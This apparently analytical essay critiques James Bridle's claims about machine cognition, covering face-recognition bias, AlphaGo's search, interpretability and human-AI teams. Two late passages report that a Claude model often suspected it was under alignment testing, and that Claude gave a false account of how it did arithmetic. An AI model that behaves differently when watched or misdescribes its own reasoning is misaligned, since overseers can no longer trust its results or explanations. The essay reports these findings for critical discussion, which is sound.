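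Officers are supposed to check the software's suggestions, but this doesn't always prevent wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine in the United States by March 2026 after false matches. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

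### Whether technology can be neutral

Bridle argues that technology embodies its makers' beliefs and desires, often unconscious ones, and calls it "nonsense" to keep separating technology from the world. Wu and Zhang argue that "like most technologies, machine learning is neutral", and that if it can reinforce human bias, it can also detect and correct that bias.

The procedure for training a network is neutral in the sense that it will fit any labels. But police buy a finished system, and somebody chose its category, examples and threshold. Bridle is right about that, but the same is true of anything people make, so the thesis can't be used to identify which systems are unjust. It also puts too much weight on the makers. At one setting, the software in the Police National Database made false matches over a hundred times as often for black people as for white people, and at another it made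 none for anyone. The police forces that wanted the worse setting knew about the fault and preferred to have the extra suspects, so an engineer's unconscious assumptions don't explain their choice.

Wu and Zhang are partly right about correction. NPL could run thousands of searches and measure the software's bias for each group, which would be much harder to do for a police officer's judgement. This works because each search has an independent right answer, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't. For criminality, the only answers available come from the police and courts whose fairness is in doubt, so a classifier that predicts convictions from faces might be more useful as evidence about judges than about defendants. Wu and Zhang say that a classifier is undeniably objective if its labels are free of human bias, and that experts can ensure this by reaching correct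 verdicts whatever the accused looks like. That would require the courts to be fair before the classifier could be.

Bridle's claim that the tank network examines its photographs "without any of the preconceptions embedded by evolution in the human brain" can be true even though the face classifiers are full of old prejudices, because the preconceptions are of different kinds. The tank network lacked a person's sense of what matters in a picture. The classifiers' prejudices come from the people who choose the examples and labels, and training favours whatever predicts those labels. A person looking at the same faces might know that a court can convict an innocent man, but the classifier has only the pictures and labels, and nothing in them marks a verdict as unjust.

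## AlphaGo and decisions that people cannot follow

Bridle accepts that people can understand a biased camera or a crime forecast, given enough time. Bridle presents the machines in the later part of "Cognition" as different, and the main evidence is a comparison of two matches. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of Go, a game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory.

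Kasparov thought some of Deep Blue's moves were so creative that a human must have intervened. According to *New Dark Age*, though, people know why the computer made them. It could look at far more positions than he could, so he was "not outthought, merely outgunned". In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo placed a stone far from the fighting. One commentator thought this was a mistake, and the professional Fan Hui, who had lost to the program months earlier, said he had never seen a human play such a move. Bridle calls the strategies behind the move "illegible", because people can see AlphaGo's moves but not how it decided on them.

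### What Deep Blue's builders understood

Deep Blue was smaller and less simple than Bridle says. It had 480 chess chips, not 14,000, according to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001). It examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. Bridle's figure of 200 million was typical only of quiet positions.

The program also followed some lines of play much further than others, and it evaluated the positions it reached using about 8,000 features, most of which the team had created or tuned by hand. One feature gave a rook credit for standing on an open column. If a pawn blocked the column but could capture an enemy pawn, the rook still got about half the credit. Campbell and colleagues say this rule was critical in the second game of the match, the one that made Kasparov suspicious.

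The builders could therefore name the ideas Deep Blue used to evaluate positions. Retracing how it reached a particular move was harder, because the search ran on hundreds of chips at once and small differences in timing could change its course. This also made faults difficult to track down. So "we understand why Deep Blue made those moves" means that people know what its features stand for and know its procedure, which they know equally well for AlphaGo.

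### How AlphaGo chose a move

Bridle describes AlphaGo as "Google Brain–powered", but Google's London laboratory, DeepMind, built it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui. The version that beat Lee worked in a similar way.

Bridle is roughly right that AlphaGo learned from millions of expert moves and then from playing itself, but it used several networks, not one. A "policy network" learned to predict the next move in 30 million positions from an internet Go server, and got 57% right on a held-out test. A copy of it then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Finally the improved copy played 30 million games against itself, and a "value network" learned to predict the winner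 from one position in each game. (Bridle says AlphaGo trained "adversarially", like image generators in which two different components compete. Its opponent was only an older copy of itself.)

To choose a move, the program ran a large number of simulations:

1. Starting from the current position, it followed the moves with the highest scores until it reached a position it had not yet explored.
2. The policy network gave every legal move in the new position a probability.
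3. The value network estimated who was winning. A much faster and cruder player also finished the game from there, and the program averaged the two results.
4. The program added this average to the record of every move along the path.

When time ran out, it played the move that the simulations had tried most often. The score in the first step was

score = *Q* + *cP*√*n* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P* is the probability the policy network gives the move, *N* is the number of simulations that have tried it, *n* is the number that have passed through the position, and *c* is a constant. The second term is larger for moves that the policy network rates as likely or that few simulations have tried.

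The program used the original network, which imitated humans, for *P*. It worked better than the stronger, self-taught copy, and Silver and colleagues think that is because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. This makes the famous move in game two more interesting. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

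An invented example shows how such a move can win. Let *c* be 5. The obvious move has a *P* of 0.4 and a *Q* of 0.10. The strange move has a *P* of 0.0001, and its *Q* is 0 until the search tries it. After 10,000 simulations, nearly all of them spent on the obvious move, the obvious move scores 0.12 and the strange move scores 0.05. After 50,000, the obvious move scores 0.109 and the strange move 0.112, so the search tries the strange move. If the result is 0.30, the strange move's score rises to about 0.36 and the search keeps going back to it. Given enough time, it becomes the most visited move.

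The engineers could read all of these quantities. Silver and colleagues report them for one decision in an informal game against Fan Hui: the estimated chance of winning after each candidate move, the separate estimates from the value network and the fast player, the probabilities from the policy network, the share of simulations each move received, and the sequence of moves the program predicted. Fan Hui played a different move in reply, but said afterwards that he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted.

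So the engineers could say that a human would almost never have played the move against Lee, and that simulations that included it had tended to end well. They couldn't say why the value network rated the resulting positions as it did, because its evaluation was spread over its weights, with no equivalent of Deep Blue's rule about rooks. Bridle is right about this part of AlphaGo, though "illegible" is too strong for the whole system. Less of the next version's play could be explained. DeepMind (2017) says that AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks and dropped the fast player, and because it wasn't trained on human games, its probabilities no longer show what a human would do.

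### Secrecy, expertise and mismatch

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons why people can't follow an algorithm. Its owner may keep it secret, people may lack the training to read it, or its mathematics may not correspond to any reasoning a person could carry out, so that even an expert with full access couldn't follow it. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and education or independent experts can deal with lack of training, but a mismatch with human reasoning requires research.

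Bridle means the mismatch between human and machine reasoning, since they write of "cognitive processes utterly unlike our own". AlphaGo is a fair example, because DeepMind published the method and its engineers were experts with full access to the program. But the reactions Bridle quotes are poor evidence of the mismatch, because being surprised by a program is different from not understanding it. The commentators and Fan Hui were astonished by a move, but Kasparov had also been astonished by one of Deep Blue's, and Bridle holds that Deep Blue was perfectly understandable.

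### The translator and the secret code

Bridle gives two more examples of machines working in ways people cannot follow. In 2016 Google found that its new translation network, trained on Japanese–English and English–Korean examples, could translate directly between Japanese and Korean. Pictures of its internal states showed sentences with the same meaning clustering together whatever their language. Bridle calls this a "metalanguage" and says such pictures are "as close as we shall ever get" to it.

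The representation was less fully shared between languages than this suggests. In *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Naveen Arivazhagan and colleagues found that direct translation between language pairs the network had not been trained on was still worse than going through English, because its representations were not shared enough between languages. Researchers have also examined representations more directly than pictures allow. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a version of the chatbot Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features for smallness and for oppositeness that were active in all three languages. When they replaced the feature for "small" with one for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language they had used.

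In the other example, two Google Brain researchers trained networks called Alice and Bob to exchange messages that a third network, Eve, couldn't read. Bridle compares the result to the encryption in private emails and concludes that "the machines are learning to keep their secrets". But Alice and Bob only had to defeat Eve, another small network, which is a very weak test of a cipher. Murilo Coutinho and colleagues showed in *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2018) that training of this kind doesn't guarantee security. When they gave Eve a stronger form of attack, Alice and Bob learned the one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher that people have known for over a century.

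### Whether people are "no closer" to understanding

Bridle wrote in 2018 that people were "no closer" to really understanding how machine learning works, however sophisticated their tools had become. One small counterexample is DeepDream, the Google program whose pictures of many-eyed dogs Bridle describes at length in the same chapter. It began as a way to find out what parts of a network respond to.

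Better evidence comes from AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still find many human chess concepts in its network, which counts against the idea that a machine that learns alone must end up thinking in wholly alien terms. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives contrary evidence from a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play.

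Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that humans don't have. They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal numbers. They looked for the simplest *v* with *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ stands for those numbers along the line of play AlphaZero preferred and *z*⁻ for the numbers along a line it rejected. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked it could learn it from examples, and if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than human games did. The first test alone removed 97.6% of the candidates.

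Then they taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions without verbal explanation, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

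Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn near the king, and then moved it to the same square. The pawn's advance let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. Anyone who knows chess can follow this once they see it.

The study is small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions of the concepts may miss something, and that the players may only have learned to look for stranger moves. The grandmasters may therefore have acquired a skill that nobody can yet put into words. This is less than a full explanation, but human coaches also pass on skills this way, and it is much more than the future Bridle foresees, one of "fruitlessly analysing the decisions of machines beyond our comprehension".

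Ordinary professionals also learned from the machines. *Computers and chess masters* describes studies which found that the quality of decisions in Go was fairly stable until a free program like AlphaGo came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years. Young players improved most. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the program and did not improve significantly, which is good evidence that the program caused the improvement.

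AlphaGo did not overturn the game. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings appeared. The changes of the 1930s had been far larger. Beheim suggests that humans and machines were converging, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the machine's play is utterly unlike people's. However, his main measure covers only the first two moves of each game, and AlphaGo's famous move came much later.

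Interpretability research has since moved on to language models, which are much larger than AlphaGo. Most researchers believed that a single neuron, one of a network's units, usually mixes unrelated concepts, so reading neurons one by one would be hopeless. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable. He estimates that about 90% of those in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. Anthropic's "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. "No closer" is now plainly false, although knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce one answer.

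Progress in understanding the inside of networks hasn't made the newest models easier to oversee. "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports tests of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, or whether it behaves as its makers intend. A model that treats a situation as a possible test may behave differently in ordinary use. Bridle argued in 2018 that people "can only adjudicate the results", but with a model like this, even the results are less trustworthy.

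### The law that machines must explain themselves

Bridle proposes adding a fourth law to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm humans and require it to obey them and to protect itself. The new law says that an intelligent machine "must be able to explain itself to humans". Bridle says that machines have already broken this law and that this "leads inescapably" to their breaking the others. According to Bridle, the result of such opacity is "always and inevitably violence".

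Bridle asserts this without arguing for it. The claim comes directly after the story of Alice and Bob, and the next paragraph returns to Kasparov. A machine whose decisions people can't explain may still follow instructions and harm nobody, as AlphaGo did. Several of the harms in the chapter came from things people could understand. The camera that South Africa used for its passbooks had a button for a brighter flash, and PredPol's formula fits on one line.

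A more modest version of Bridle's argument would be easier to defend. If someone loses their liberty, a job or a loan because of a machine's output and nobody can tell them why, they can't point out a mistake. That is a strong reason to require explanations when machines make decisions about people, but only a weak reason to require them for moves in Go.

Even then, the law as Bridle words it requires the wrong thing, because a machine can give a false explanation. Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers knew this was wrong only because they had looked inside the model. A better law would require that people be able to check the explanation.

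### Advanced Chess and human–AI teams

Bridle's other response is cooperation. The year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov introduced Advanced Chess, also called centaur chess, in which each side is a human with a computer. Bridle reports that a skilled player with a weaker computer will beat even the most powerful program, and concludes more generally that "mindful, thoughtful cooperation" is the only strategy that can last.

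This claim once had some support. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an open tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. But the notes to *New Dark Age* cite a BBC Future article from December 2015, two years before AlphaZero, and chess programs have become far stronger since. The claim is almost certainly no longer true. When a program is much stronger than the person using it, most of that person's corrections will be mistakes. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may consult any program, nearly every game is now a draw, so the humans seldom find a win that their opponents' programs have missed.

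Research outside chess has found similar results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, a human and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to outperform their stronger member when that was the human, and to do worse than it when that was the AI. They did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions. If this pattern holds, Bridle's advice will become less useful for improving performance as machines get better.

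Bridle also hoped that people would gain more insight by playing alongside machines than through "post hoc analysis". The evidence from chess and Go mostly supports post hoc analysis instead. The grandmasters in Schut's study learned by studying solutions that AlphaZero had worked out, and Go professionals could use the new programs to review positions after a game.

There are still reasons other than winning to keep a human involved, such as having someone who can be held responsible. Whether this works depends on whether the person or the machine is in charge. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow calls a person with a helpful machine a centaur and a person who serves a machine a "reverse centaur". One of his examples is a hospital that dismisses most of its radiologists and keeps a few to approve an AI's readings at high speed. They can't check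 the scans properly at that pace, but they will take the blame for the errors. Kasparov's centaur is also a human working with a machine, but one with the time and authority to overrule it.
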